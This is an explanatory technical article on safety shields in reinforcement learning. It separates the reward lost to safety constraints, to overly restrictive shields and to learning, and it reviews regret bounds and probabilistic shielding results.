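# What a safety shield costs a learning agent, and what regret bounds hold under hard safety constraints

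## What a shield is and the three ways safety costs reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The agent tries some actions without yet knowing their consequences, and in a vehicle or a clinic some of those consequences are unacceptable. A shield is a component that checks each action the agent proposes, during and after training, and blocks or replaces any it cannot accept as safe. Control engineers call it a safety filter. Shielded reinforcement learning began with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2018. The paper added a shield to a learning agent, taking the idea from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves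 properties of programs.

Safety of this kind usually reduces the reward an agent earns. Some of the loss comes from the safety requirement itself, some from a shield that forbids more than the requirement does, and some from the time the agent needs to learn. These losses have different remedies, so anyone choosing a shielded learner needs to tell them apart.

### Agents, policies and value

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone on a grid as its example. The states are the cells of the grid and the actions are the four compass directions. Because of a south-west wind, a drone that flies north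 reaches the next cell north with probability p and drifts to the north-east with probability 1 − p.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives either one action or a probability for each. The value of a policy π, written V(π), is the total reward it earns on average. Where the task has no natural end, the sum needs a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

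V(π) = average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. When a task is divided into episodes of fixed length, such as one delivery, the value is the expected total reward for one episode. The simplest case is the bandit, a problem with one decision per round and nothing carried over between rounds. Its options are called "arms", after the levers of slot machines.

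### Safe sets and shields

A failure state is a state that the agent must not enter, such as a collision. An agent can lose the ability to prevent a failure well before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The inflow adds 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, the outflow removes 0 to 1, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 94 + 3 × 2 = 100, which counts as a failure, so the shield forbids opening it at any level above 93. If the valve has just opened at 97 litres, the tank has not failed yet, but the agent can no longer rule out an overflow.

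A safe set is a set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. In every state in the set, at least one action is certain to keep the agent in the set. The largest such set is the maximal safe set. For a finite model, a computer can find it by working backwards from failure. It starts with a list of the failure states, adds every state where each available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. The states not on the list are the maximal safe set.

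This calculation takes too much computation for large systems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of the exact method for continuous systems at six state dimensions. Designers therefore often use a smaller safe set, which protects just as well but makes the shield forbid some safe behaviour.

There are two places to put a shield. A pre-shield comes before the agent's choice and offers it only the safe actions. A post-shield comes after the choice: it passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define both through the risk of an action, meaning the probability of failure if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. With a limit ε on the risk of action a in state s:

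- pre-shield(s) = all actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ ε
- post-shield(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ ε, and otherwise a replacement f(s, a)

When a shield rejects an action, it switches to a fallback policy f, which the user chooses. The fallback can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that ranks highest in the agent's own estimates. In some states, no action meets the limit. The pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer then offers the least risky actions, which is sensible, though the limit no longer holds in those states.

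With a post-shield, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing the action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training because the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

A baseline policy is one that the operator knows, before learning starts, to satisfy the constraint, usually with poor reward. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) it is a company's existing strategy, and in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) one example is a conservative medical treatment with known risk. Unlike a fallback policy, which gets the agent out of trouble in a particular state, a baseline gives the learner something permissible to do from the first round. *Contextual Bandits with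 Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) calls a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in its setting because the constraint applies from that round on. One policy can serve as both fallback and baseline. Many of the bounds on learning depend on how far the baseline stays below the permitted cost.

### Five kinds of constraint

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and a result for one of them seldom carries over unchanged to another. Five recur:

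- **No failure ever:** the agent never enters a failure state, with probability 1.
- **Failure probability at most ν:** the probability of ever reaching a failure state is at most ν, for example 0.01.
- **Expected cost per episode below a threshold:** each step has a cost beside its reward, and the expected total cost of an episode stays within a budget.
- **Expected cost of every single action below a threshold:** the same idea applied to each decision separately, so that a cheap action cannot pay for an expensive one.
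- **Total reward never far below a baseline's:** at every point so far, the learner has earned at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned.

A constrained MDP has a cost as well as a reward, and limits the expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as one of the most popular formulations, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) gives a commercial example of the constraint on total reward. With α = 0.1, a company that experiments with its website loses at most 10% of the revenue the default site would have earned.

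A budget on expected cost may be a poor safety constraint when the cost represents an accident. Suppose each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode. A policy that collides once in 100 episodes satisfies the constraint, so 10,000 episodes of training may include about 100 collisions. Oh and colleagues object that constrained MDPs permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs. This objection matters little for energy use or delay, where the operator cares about the average.

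The constraints are still related, because the probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of visits, a fact that Wachi and colleagues use. A limit of 0.01 expected visits therefore also keeps the failure probability at or below 0.01. But limiting the failure probability to 0.01 doesn't keep the expected number of visits that low. An agent that fails in one episode out of 100 and then stays in the unsafe state for 50 steps averages 0.5 visits per episode.

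A hard constraint must hold in every round, step or episode, including those in which the agent is still learning. Any of the five can be hard in this sense. "Hard" describes when the constraint applies, not how certain we can be that the learner satisfies it.

### Certain guarantees and probable ones

A shield against every failure can guarantee that none occurs, whatever the learning algorithm proposes, as long as the agent starts inside the safe set and the environment does nothing that the shield's model rules out. The condition about the model matters a great deal in practice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield will not protect against reaching a state that its model wrongly marks as harmless.

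A limit ν on the failure probability can also be certain, in the sense that one can prove from the model that the probability stays at or below ν. But the proof has to cover the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard probabilistic shields judge each action locally and do not guarantee the limit overall.

Constraints on cost and reward usually come with weaker guarantees, because the learner has to estimate the costs from noisy observations. A typical learner puts an interval around each estimate (half its length is the confidence width) and takes only actions that satisfy the constraint even at the pessimistic end of the interval. The constraint holds whenever all the intervals contain the true values, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ for a δ chosen by the designer. *Contextual Combinatorial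 Conservative Bandits* (2019), for example, shows that its algorithms keep total reward close enough to the baseline's in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The limit ν applies to accidents in the world, while δ is the chance that the learner's data are misleading. With δ = 0.05, up to about 5 in 100 independent training runs may break the constraint at some point, and the theory doesn't limit how badly. Even in the other runs, a single episode can exceed the threshold, because the constraint limits an expected value.

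Some papers impose stricter safety constraints. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the baseline constraint to the rewards the learner collects, rather than to their expected values as in earlier work. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which constraints must hold with probability 1, even during training.

### Regret

Regret is the total reward lost over T rounds or episodes against a named comparison policy. If π* is the comparison policy and πₜ is the policy that the agent runs in episode t, then

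Regret(T) = the sum, over t = 1 to T, of V(π*) − V(πₜ).

In a bandit, each arm adds to the regret the gap between its average reward and the best arm's, multiplied by the number of times the learner played it. The total regret is the sum over all arms.

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Bounds proportional to √T are common. For example, a regret of 20√T is 200 after 100 episodes, or 2 per episode, and 2,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.2 per episode. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing the same average amount per episode however long it trains.

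A safety constraint can add to regret without changing its rate of growth. In *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits*, the regret bound for the unconstrained learner grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The requirement to stay close to the baseline adds a term that grows only logarithmically, so it is comparatively small over a long run. This term does not measure reward that a shield makes unreachable.

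### Splitting the loss into three parts

Three values are enough to separate the costs. V(free) is the value of the best policy with no constraint at all. V(safe) is the value of the best safe policy, the one with the highest reward among all policies that satisfy the true constraint. V(shielded) is the value of the best policy that the shield allows. Then, for the policy πₜ that the agent runs in episode t,

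V(free) − V(πₜ) = [V(free) − V(safe)] + [V(safe) − V(shielded)] + [V(shielded) − V(πₜ)].

The intermediate values cancel, so the equation is true by arithmetic. It is useful because each bracket answers to a different remedy.

V(free) − V(safe) is the reward lost to the constraint itself. Every learner that satisfies the constraint loses this reward, with or without a shield, and the loss changes only if the requirement or the system changes (with better brakes, for example). The loss can be zero, as in a bandit that must earn nearly as much as its baseline. The best arm by definition earns at least as much as the baseline on average, so the constraint restricts the learner while it searches for the optimum but doesn't change the optimum.

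V(safe) − V(shielded) is the lasting loss, which no amount of learning removes while the shield stays fixed. It arises when the shield uses a safe set that is too small, or a model too coarse to separate some safe actions from dangerous ones. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive set may keep the agent from earning high reward, and they prove that the loss disappears for a perfect shield, one that steps in only when an action could take the agent out of the maximal safe set. If a faulty shield lets unsafe actions through, the difference can even be negative, because the agent may earn more than the best safe policy by breaking the constraint. A high reward therefore doesn't show that the shield is working well.

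The regret of learning within the shield is V(shielded) − V(πₜ), summed over the episodes. This is the part that training reduces. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield and the environment together form an MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one, provided the learner can observe the shield's state where it matters and the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule. The algorithm then approaches the best policy of the combined MDP, which may or may not be the best safe policy, depending on the shield.

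A reward curve that has stopped rising is therefore poor evidence that the loss is permanent. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions in order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. The agent that proposed a ranked list of three actions, and was not penalized when the shield corrected it, found the optimal path. Shielded agents that proposed a single action or were penalized for corrections ended up with worse paths. The shield enforced the same safety rule throughout, so the difference came from how the agents learned.

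Telling whether lost reward is due to the safety requirement or is a lasting loss caused by the shield takes a clear statement of the requirement. In a second drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind displaces the drone with 5% probability, and the shields limit the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The shields that allow some risk let the drone pass between two buildings, while the zero-risk shield sends it all the way round and ends with lower reward. If the operator requires zero risk over those 20 steps, the reward lost on the detour is due to the requirement, not the shield. If the operator would accept a properly enforced risk of 5%, much of the same reward may be a lasting loss that a better shield would recover.

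### An example with three delivery routes

A company sends out one delivery per episode and wants no accident ever. It has a choice of three routes:

| Route | Best pay per episode | Safe? | Allowed by the shield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff road | 10 | no | no |
| Valley road | 8 | yes, but not certified | no |
| Ring road | 5 | yes, and certified | yes |

The valley road is safe in fact, but the shield's model is too coarse to prove it, so the shield sends every delivery round the ring road. The price of the constraint is 10 − 8 = 2 per episode and the lasting loss is 8 − 5 = 3. The agent still has things to learn on the ring road, such as when to leave and how much to load, and 5 is what it earns once it does these well. Suppose its regret against that best performance is 20√T. (This means a loss of 20 in the first episode, which is possible if late parcels incur penalties.)

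| Episodes T | Constraint, 2T | Shield, 3T | Learning, 20√T | Loss against the valley road, 3T + 20√T | The same, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 63 | 93 | 9.3 |
| 44 | 88 | 132 | 133 | 265 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 632 | 3,632 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 3.2 |

At first the agent loses more to learning than to the shield. The shield's total overtakes learning's after about 44 episodes, where 3T = 20√T, and the gap keeps growing. After 10,000 episodes, an algorithm that learned with half the regret would have saved the company 1,000. Certifying the valley road at the start would have saved the 30,000 lost to the shield, minus any extra regret from learning to use a second road.

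If regret over T episodes is c√T and the shield's lasting loss is g per episode, the shield's total loss exceeds the regret after (c/g)² episodes. With a lasting loss of 0.3 instead of 3, that takes about 4,400 episodes, so a company that plans to run only a few hundred would do better to work on faster learning.

A paper on this learner could truthfully report no accidents and regret of 20√T, which is sublinear, using the best use of the ring road as the comparison policy. Against the valley road, the same learner on the same deliveries has a loss of 3T + 20√T, which grows linearly, and its average loss per episode never falls below 3. Anyone judging such a claim therefore needs to find the comparison policy before looking at the rate.

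Published results differ in the policy they compare the learner with. Oh and colleagues use the best policy among all those that never fail, which is the valley road in the example. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* also uses a demanding standard, the policy a decision maker would follow if the true rewards and costs were known. The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues covers only the MDP that the shield and the environment form together, so on its own it guarantees no more than the ring road. Adding T times the lasting loss to a regret bound for this combined MDP gives a bound against the best safe policy. If the exact loss is unknown, an upper bound on it can be used instead.

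## Bounding the lasting loss of a shield that forbids every failure

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a perfect shield causes no lasting loss. Most working shields keep the agent within a smaller set than the maximal safe set, so their designers need a bound on the resulting loss. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives a bound that depends on how often the shield would block the best safe policy and how much the blocked actions are worth.

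### The theorem for a perfect shield

Oh and colleagues define a safety-critical MDP as an ordinary MDP with an added set of failure states, which the agent must have zero probability of ever entering. It is the extreme case of a constrained MDP, with a cost budget of zero.

Within the maximal safe set, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in the set. A policy that uses only safe actions never fails. Any other policy has some chance of leaving the set, and outside it no policy is certain to avoid failure. The best safe policy is therefore the best policy that uses only safe actions.

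Write φ(s, a) for the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes action a in state s. The shield is perfect if, everywhere in the maximal safe set,

- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second condition rules out needless interventions, and it is the hard one to meet.

The proof treats the shield as part of the environment, so the agent doesn't need to know that the shield exists. In what the paper calls the filtered MDP, an agent that proposes action a in state s gets the reward and next state that result from taking φ(s, a).

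The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the shield changes over time. (There are also some technical conditions on the sets and functions.) The argument then has four steps:

1. **Safety.** The shield executes only safe actions, so an agent that starts in the maximal safe set never leaves it.
2. **Convergence.** As in the argument of Alshiekh and colleagues, an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions still hold, such as trying the actions often enough.
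3. **Equal optimum.** The best value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. In the filtered MDP the maximum runs over all proposals, each counted as the action that replaces it. Every replacement is safe, and every safe action replaces itself, so the maximum really runs over the safe actions. The safety-critical MDP has the same equation. With γ below 1 the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two optimal values agree in every state.
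4. **Deployment.** A policy earns the same in the filtered MDP as it earns in the real one with the shield switched on. If training gets within ε of the optimum of the filtered MDP, the shielded policy is within ε of the best safe policy.

The delivery routes from the previous section illustrate the third step. A perfect shield allows the valley road and replaces the unsafe cliff road with, say, the ring road. The agent then finds that proposing the valley road earns 8 and proposing either of the other roads earns 5, so it settles on the valley road. A poor fallback policy doesn't change this result, since the agent can always propose the best safe action.

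The agent still doesn't get the cliff road's reward of 10, because the theorem compares it only with the best safe policy. The theorem also doesn't limit how long training takes. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work, so an operator who can run only 1,000 episodes has no guarantee about the reward in those episodes.

Two of the theorem's assumptions exclude common situations. First, an action counts as safe only if every possible next state, however improbable, is in the maximal safe set. If the model uses a normal distribution for wind, gusts of any strength are possible, and that set may well be empty. The designer then has to assume a strongest gust or use a shield that allows some risk. Second, the shield must be fixed, so the theorem doesn't apply while engineers are still refining the shield during training, but it does once they stop.

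### What the driving experiments support

Oh and colleagues tested their method on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. They used its Car robot, which has two separately driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing the wall of a square arena. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle closely and fast, and must stay inside the surrounding wall.

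The car's observations have 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for an exact calculation of the maximal safe set. The researchers instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, together with a fallback policy, and built two shields from them:

- The value-based shield looks up the estimate and overrides the proposed action if the estimate is too low.
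- The rollout-based shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car reaches a near standstill, which is a state known to be safe.

Both shields were used with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm for continuous actions. The baselines were SAC without a shield, where any violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which keeps the expected cost within a limit. Each method ran with five random seeds. The main comparison was after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

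| Method | Violations on Goal | Violations on Circle | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based shield | none | none | level with plain SAC | highest |
| SAC with value-based shield | some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | level with plain SAC | level with plain SAC |
| SAC without a shield | second most | most | (comparison) | (comparison) |
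| CPO | most | second most | lower, level after longer training | very low, level after longer training |

The zero violations agree with the first part of the theorem, but they cover only the training of the task policy. The researchers had already trained the safety policy for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times the training in the main comparison. This pretraining takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real car it could involve the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

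The returns are weaker evidence that a perfect shield has no lasting loss, because neither shield is known to be perfect. The rollout-based shield is safe, but it rejects a safe action whenever its fallback policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better fallback could. The value-based shield can both reject safe actions and allow unsafe ones, and its violations show that it did allow unsafe ones. The researchers also chose its threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best combination of return and violations, which makes the result look somewhat better.

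We also have no measurement of the best safe policy in either task, only of what other algorithms learned. On Circle, plain SAC was free to use any safe policy, including the one the shielded agent executed, which would have earned it the same return. It earned less, so it had not learned the best policy available to it, perhaps because its exploration was poor or its network too limited. The shielded agent's higher return therefore shows that the shield helped learning, but not whether the shield ruled out an even better safe policy.

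The Goal task is also a mild test because, as Oh and colleagues note, the shortest path often avoids the pillars and the wall anyway. A shield that is much too cautious near obstacles would therefore reduce reward only slightly. A stricter test would use a system small enough to compute both the maximal safe set and the best safe policy, and compare a perfect shield with several that protect smaller sets.

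### The loss when the safe set is too small

The performance difference lemma compares the values of two policies. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, credit it to Kakade and Langford, who published it in 2002. The lemma uses the advantage of an action over a policy π′. This is the total reward from taking the action once and following π′ afterwards, minus the total from following π′ straight away:

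V(π) − V(π′) = 1/(1−γ) × the average advantage over π′ of the actions that π takes.

A visit at step t has weight (1−γ)γᵗ in the average, and these weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first step has weight 0.01 and step 100 has weight about 0.0037.

To see why the lemma holds, let the agent follow π for t steps and π′ from then on. Letting π choose one more action changes the expected total by γᵗ times the average advantage of that action. Over all steps, these changes add up to the expected total under π minus the expected total under π′. The factor 1/(1−γ) in the lemma cancels the 1−γ in the weights.

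Now let π be the best safe policy and π′ the best policy that the shield allows. Episodes start inside the shield's set. The visits of the best safe policy fall into two groups:

- **Permitted visits**, where the agent is in the shield's set and the shield would accept the action. The advantage here is zero or negative. If it were positive, the shielded agent could earn more by taking the action, and π′ wouldn't be the best policy the shield allows.
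- **Blocked visits**, where the shield would reject the action. Every visit to a state outside the shield's set also counts as blocked, because the shielded agent never gets there.

Leaving out the permitted visits can only increase the average. Replacing each blocked advantage by the largest one, A, increases it again or leaves it unchanged. If b is the share of discounted visits that are blocked, then

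V(safe) − V(shielded) ≤ b × A / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, b = 0.02 and A = 0.5, the lasting loss is at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can reach 100, so the shield reduces it by at most 1% of that range, equivalent to losing 0.01 at every step.

Advantages outside the shield's set depend on what the shielded agent would do there. The designer can choose any fixed rule for those states, such as the fallback policy, because the lemma holds for all of them. A rule that returns the system to the set and keeps earning reward usually gives a smaller bound than one that stops the system.

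The bound depends on where the best safe policy goes, and the size of the shield's set matters only insofar as it restricts that policy. In the hot-water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, the exact shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Suppose an engineer lowers the limit to 70. If the best safe policy opens the valve only at 50 litres or less, then b = 0 and the stricter shield causes no lasting loss. If the best safe policy tops up the tank at 80 litres whenever hot water is cheap, the stricter shield blocks the action that saves money.

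Wagener and colleagues had already published a bound that measures blocking differently. In their method, an intervention ends the training episode with a penalty of 1, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most 2P/(1−γ) + ε, where P is the discounted probability that the shield would have blocked the comparison policy at least once and ε is the remaining training error.

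P can be far larger than b. Suppose a shield's model cannot certify a safe manoeuvre that ends inside the shield's set, and the best safe policy performs it at step 23 and every 50 steps after that. With γ = 0.99, b is about 0.02 while P is about 0.79, because most of the weight of P lies on horizons that include the first manoeuvre. If the largest advantage is 0.5, the bound from blocked visits is 1.0. The published bound is 157 before adding ε, which is uninformative because the total reward cannot exceed 100. A tighter form in the same paper replaces 2/(1−γ) with 1 + 1/(1−γ) and gives 79.

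The bound of Wagener and colleagues doesn't require estimating an advantage. It works well if the shield rarely blocks the best safe policy during a run. For example, if P = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 plus ε. When the assumptions of both bounds hold, a designer can compute both and use the smaller.

If P = 0, the loss is at most ε. In the setting of that paper, where a failure ends all further reward, Oh and colleagues proved a matching optimality guarantee four years earlier under a weaker condition: the shield can be imperfect as long as it never blocks the best safe policy. The advantage of the newer theorem is that, with a perfect shield, nobody needs to know in advance which safe policy is best, and the same shield works for any task with the same dynamics and failure states.

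### Whether filtering must cost performance

Oh and colleagues say their theorem corrects a common misconception, that safety filtering limits the performance an agent can reach. One of the four works they cite for this view is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), which is about shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, an operation called projection.

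Projection picks the nearest safe action, which may be a poor one. Suppose a vehicle can choose any steering value from −2 to 2, and values from −1 to 1 are safe. The agent estimates a total reward of 10 for steering at 2, 3 for steering at 1, and 6 for steering at −0.5, the most of any safe value. It proposes 2, the shield changes this to 1, and the vehicle gets 3 instead of 6. The estimate of 10 may also be wrong, because an agent that has only executed safe actions has no data on unsafe ones.

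This loss comes from how the agent uses the shield, since the shield would have accepted −0.5. Gros and colleagues recommend that an agent that estimates the value of each action search for the best one among the safe actions, with no projection afterwards. They prove that this gives the best policy for the given safe set if the estimates are correct. Crediting each proposal with the reward of its replacement, as in the filtered MDP, also solves the problem, because the agent learns that proposing 2 yields a reward of only 3 and proposes −0.5 instead.

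Gros and colleagues found a related fault in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases reward. Once a proposed action lies outside the safe set, moving it further out may leave the executed action unchanged. An algorithm that doesn't account for this computes the wrong direction. For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues correct the gradient by removing the directions in which the shield blocks any change. For stochastic policies, the algorithm has to evaluate the policy at the proposed action and the advantage at the executed one.

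The paper therefore gives little support to the view that filtering must reduce performance. It identifies faults in learning and shows how to repair them, but it does not establish how large the loss from projection is. The subtitle of *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) states the underlying choice, whether to safeguard the policy or the environment. In practice, it is better for an operator to train the agent with the shield in place. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier studies in control found that a policy unaware of its shield may repeatedly propose unsafe actions, making the system oscillate between the proposals and the corrections.

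A second work on their list, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), raises a problem that better learning within a fixed shield cannot solve. Its method plans ahead with a statistical model, puts confidence intervals around the system's predicted path, and guarantees safety with high probability. But any method that requires safety across a whole interval has to reject some paths that are actually safe, and it rejects more of them when the intervals are wide. If the best safe policy needs one of those paths, the agent loses reward until more data narrow the intervals.

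The older view is right about shields that protect too small a set and about agents that learn as if the shield were absent, but it is wrong about filtering in general. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report a comparable result for shields that also make the agent reach certain goals again and again. The agent's reward can stay arbitrarily close to the unshielded optimum, provided the agent can travel between any two states of the region where it can meet the requirement.

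### Finding where to enlarge the safe set

Extending a safe set takes calculation, testing or new measurements, so it pays to begin where the present set costs most. A simulator makes it possible to find those places:

1. **Find a good safe policy in simulation.** Accidents there are harmless, so the agent can train without the shield and with a heavy penalty for failure. Keep the best policy that never fails in a long test.
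2. **Run it with the shield as an observer.** The shield records which actions it would block but changes nothing. Give each visit its weight (1−γ)γᵗ and add up the weights of the blocked visits to estimate b.
3. **Estimate the advantages.** Train a second agent with the shield active. From each blocked visit, simulate the blocked action followed by the shielded policy, and compare the total with that of the shielded policy alone.
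4. **Rank the places.** Multiply each place's share of visits by its average advantage and divide by 1−γ.

The average can replace the largest advantage in the bound, which makes the bound tighter. An invented example with γ = 0.99 shows how much difference this makes:

| Place where the shield blocks the policy | Share of visits | Average advantage | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
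| Narrow gate | 0.004 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Wet bend | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Loading bay | 0.030 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The contributions add up to 0.81. Applying the largest advantage to all blocked visits would give at least 100 × 0.049 × 1.5 = 7.35. The gate accounts for about three quarters of the bound even though the shield intervenes most often at the loading bay, so an engineer who only counted interventions would start with the wrong location.

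The simulated policy may not be the best safe policy. The lemma works for any comparison policy, but the result then covers only the gap to that policy, and the gap between it and the best safe policy must be added. The shielded agent also needs enough training. If permitted actions still have a clearly positive average advantage, the agent hasn't yet learned everything the shield allows.

Some of the blocks will be correct. A run of 3,000 test episodes without an accident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, so the simulated policy may be taking a risk that the shield rightly forbids. An exact calculation for the area around the gate, or a longer look ahead, can show whether the danger is real. If it is, the reward lost there is due to the constraint itself, and the set should stay as it is.

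If the action is safe, the designer has several ways to prove it. A finer model may separate the safe approach to the gate from the dangerous one, and new measurements may narrow the intervals around the predictions. Adding a second fallback policy can also help, because the safe sets of the two policies combine into a larger safe set. From any state in either set, the agent has an action that keeps it in that set.

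The extension has to cover the whole excursion, from the first blocked action to the agent's return to the safe set, so it is best to rank the excursion as one place. If the set included the gate but not the road behind it, the agent would have no certified action after passing through, and the set wouldn't be safe. After each extension, the shielded agent needs to be retrained and the ranking recalculated, because access to the gate can change the value of the loading bay. Further extension isn't worthwhile once the remaining loss per episode, multiplied by the number of planned episodes, is smaller than the cost of certifying the next place.

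## Choosing a shield when some risk of failure is allowed

Certifying more of the safe set recovers reward only where the blocked actions are safe. On a slippery floor or in traffic, nearly every useful action has a small chance of leading to failure, so a shield that allows no risk of failure has to block nearly every useful action. Heck and colleagues, who call this the classical shield, tested it on a grid of 5 by 3 cells with slippery patches and a pit. It allowed only 2% of the actions proposed by an agent trained purely for reward. Without a shield, this agent had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit, so an operator who accepts a 20% risk would have no reason to block any of its actions.

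In some systems, every policy carries some risk of failure. The operator then has to set an acceptable failure probability ν, and the shield has to keep the agent's probability of failure at or below ν. This is harder than forbidding failure, because risk accumulates over a run while the shield allows or blocks actions one at a time.

### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed what later work calls the δ-shield. With the risk of an action defined as before, this shield allows action a in state s if

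δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s.

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1, actions with up to twice the smallest risk when δ = 0.5, and every action when δ = 0. Jansen and colleagues made the limit relative to the smallest risk because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit might leave the agent with no action. A relative limit always allows the safest one.

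The δ-shield compares two risks by their ratio, so if one action has zero risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action with a positive risk, however small. The δ-shield is then as strict as the classical one. This happened in all four models that Heck and colleagues tested. They also tried an additive version, which avoids the problem by limiting the difference between the two risks.

Neither version limits the failure probability of a whole run. An example from the same paper has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between a cautious action and a bold one that fails immediately with probability 0.1. The third stage fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The totals are:

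- cautious twice: 0.1
- bold once: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19
- bold twice: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271

With a limit of 0.2, the agent may take the bold action once but not twice. At either stage, the bold action has a risk of 0.19 and the cautious action a risk of 0.1, because the definition of risk assumes safe behaviour afterwards. A δ-shield with δ up to about 0.53 therefore allows both bold actions, and the agent breaks the limit. A larger δ blocks both, even though the agent could take one and stay within the limit. No value of δ works, because whether the second bold action should be allowed depends on what happened at the first stage.

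A fixed limit on each action has the same flaw. The shield allows the bold action at the second stage because its risk of 0.19 is below 0.2, even though the agent may already have taken a 10% risk. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any action after which the threshold is still attainable "when ignoring past risk".

When no action meets a fixed limit, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the safest one, much as Pranger and Könighofer do, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action whose safety probability is within a margin κ of the best. The second paper's shield checks safety over a fixed number of steps ahead, so risk can also build up from one stretch of a run to the next. If each of 100 successive stretches had a 1% chance of failure,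 the run would fail with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Such shields can still make accidents less frequent. Jansen and colleagues report that shielded learning led to fewer safety violations and better policies than unshielded learning in Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse. But an operator who needs ν as a hard constraint must use a shield that accounts for the whole run.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

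Keeping such an account isn't enough to reproduce the strong guarantees of the classical shield. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues considered two properties:

- **Safe for every policy:** whatever the agent proposes, the shielded run fails with probability at most ν.
- **Fully permissive:** every policy that satisfies the limit by itself runs unchanged.

For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield has both properties. The proof covers shields that use the full history of the run and policies that choose actions at random.

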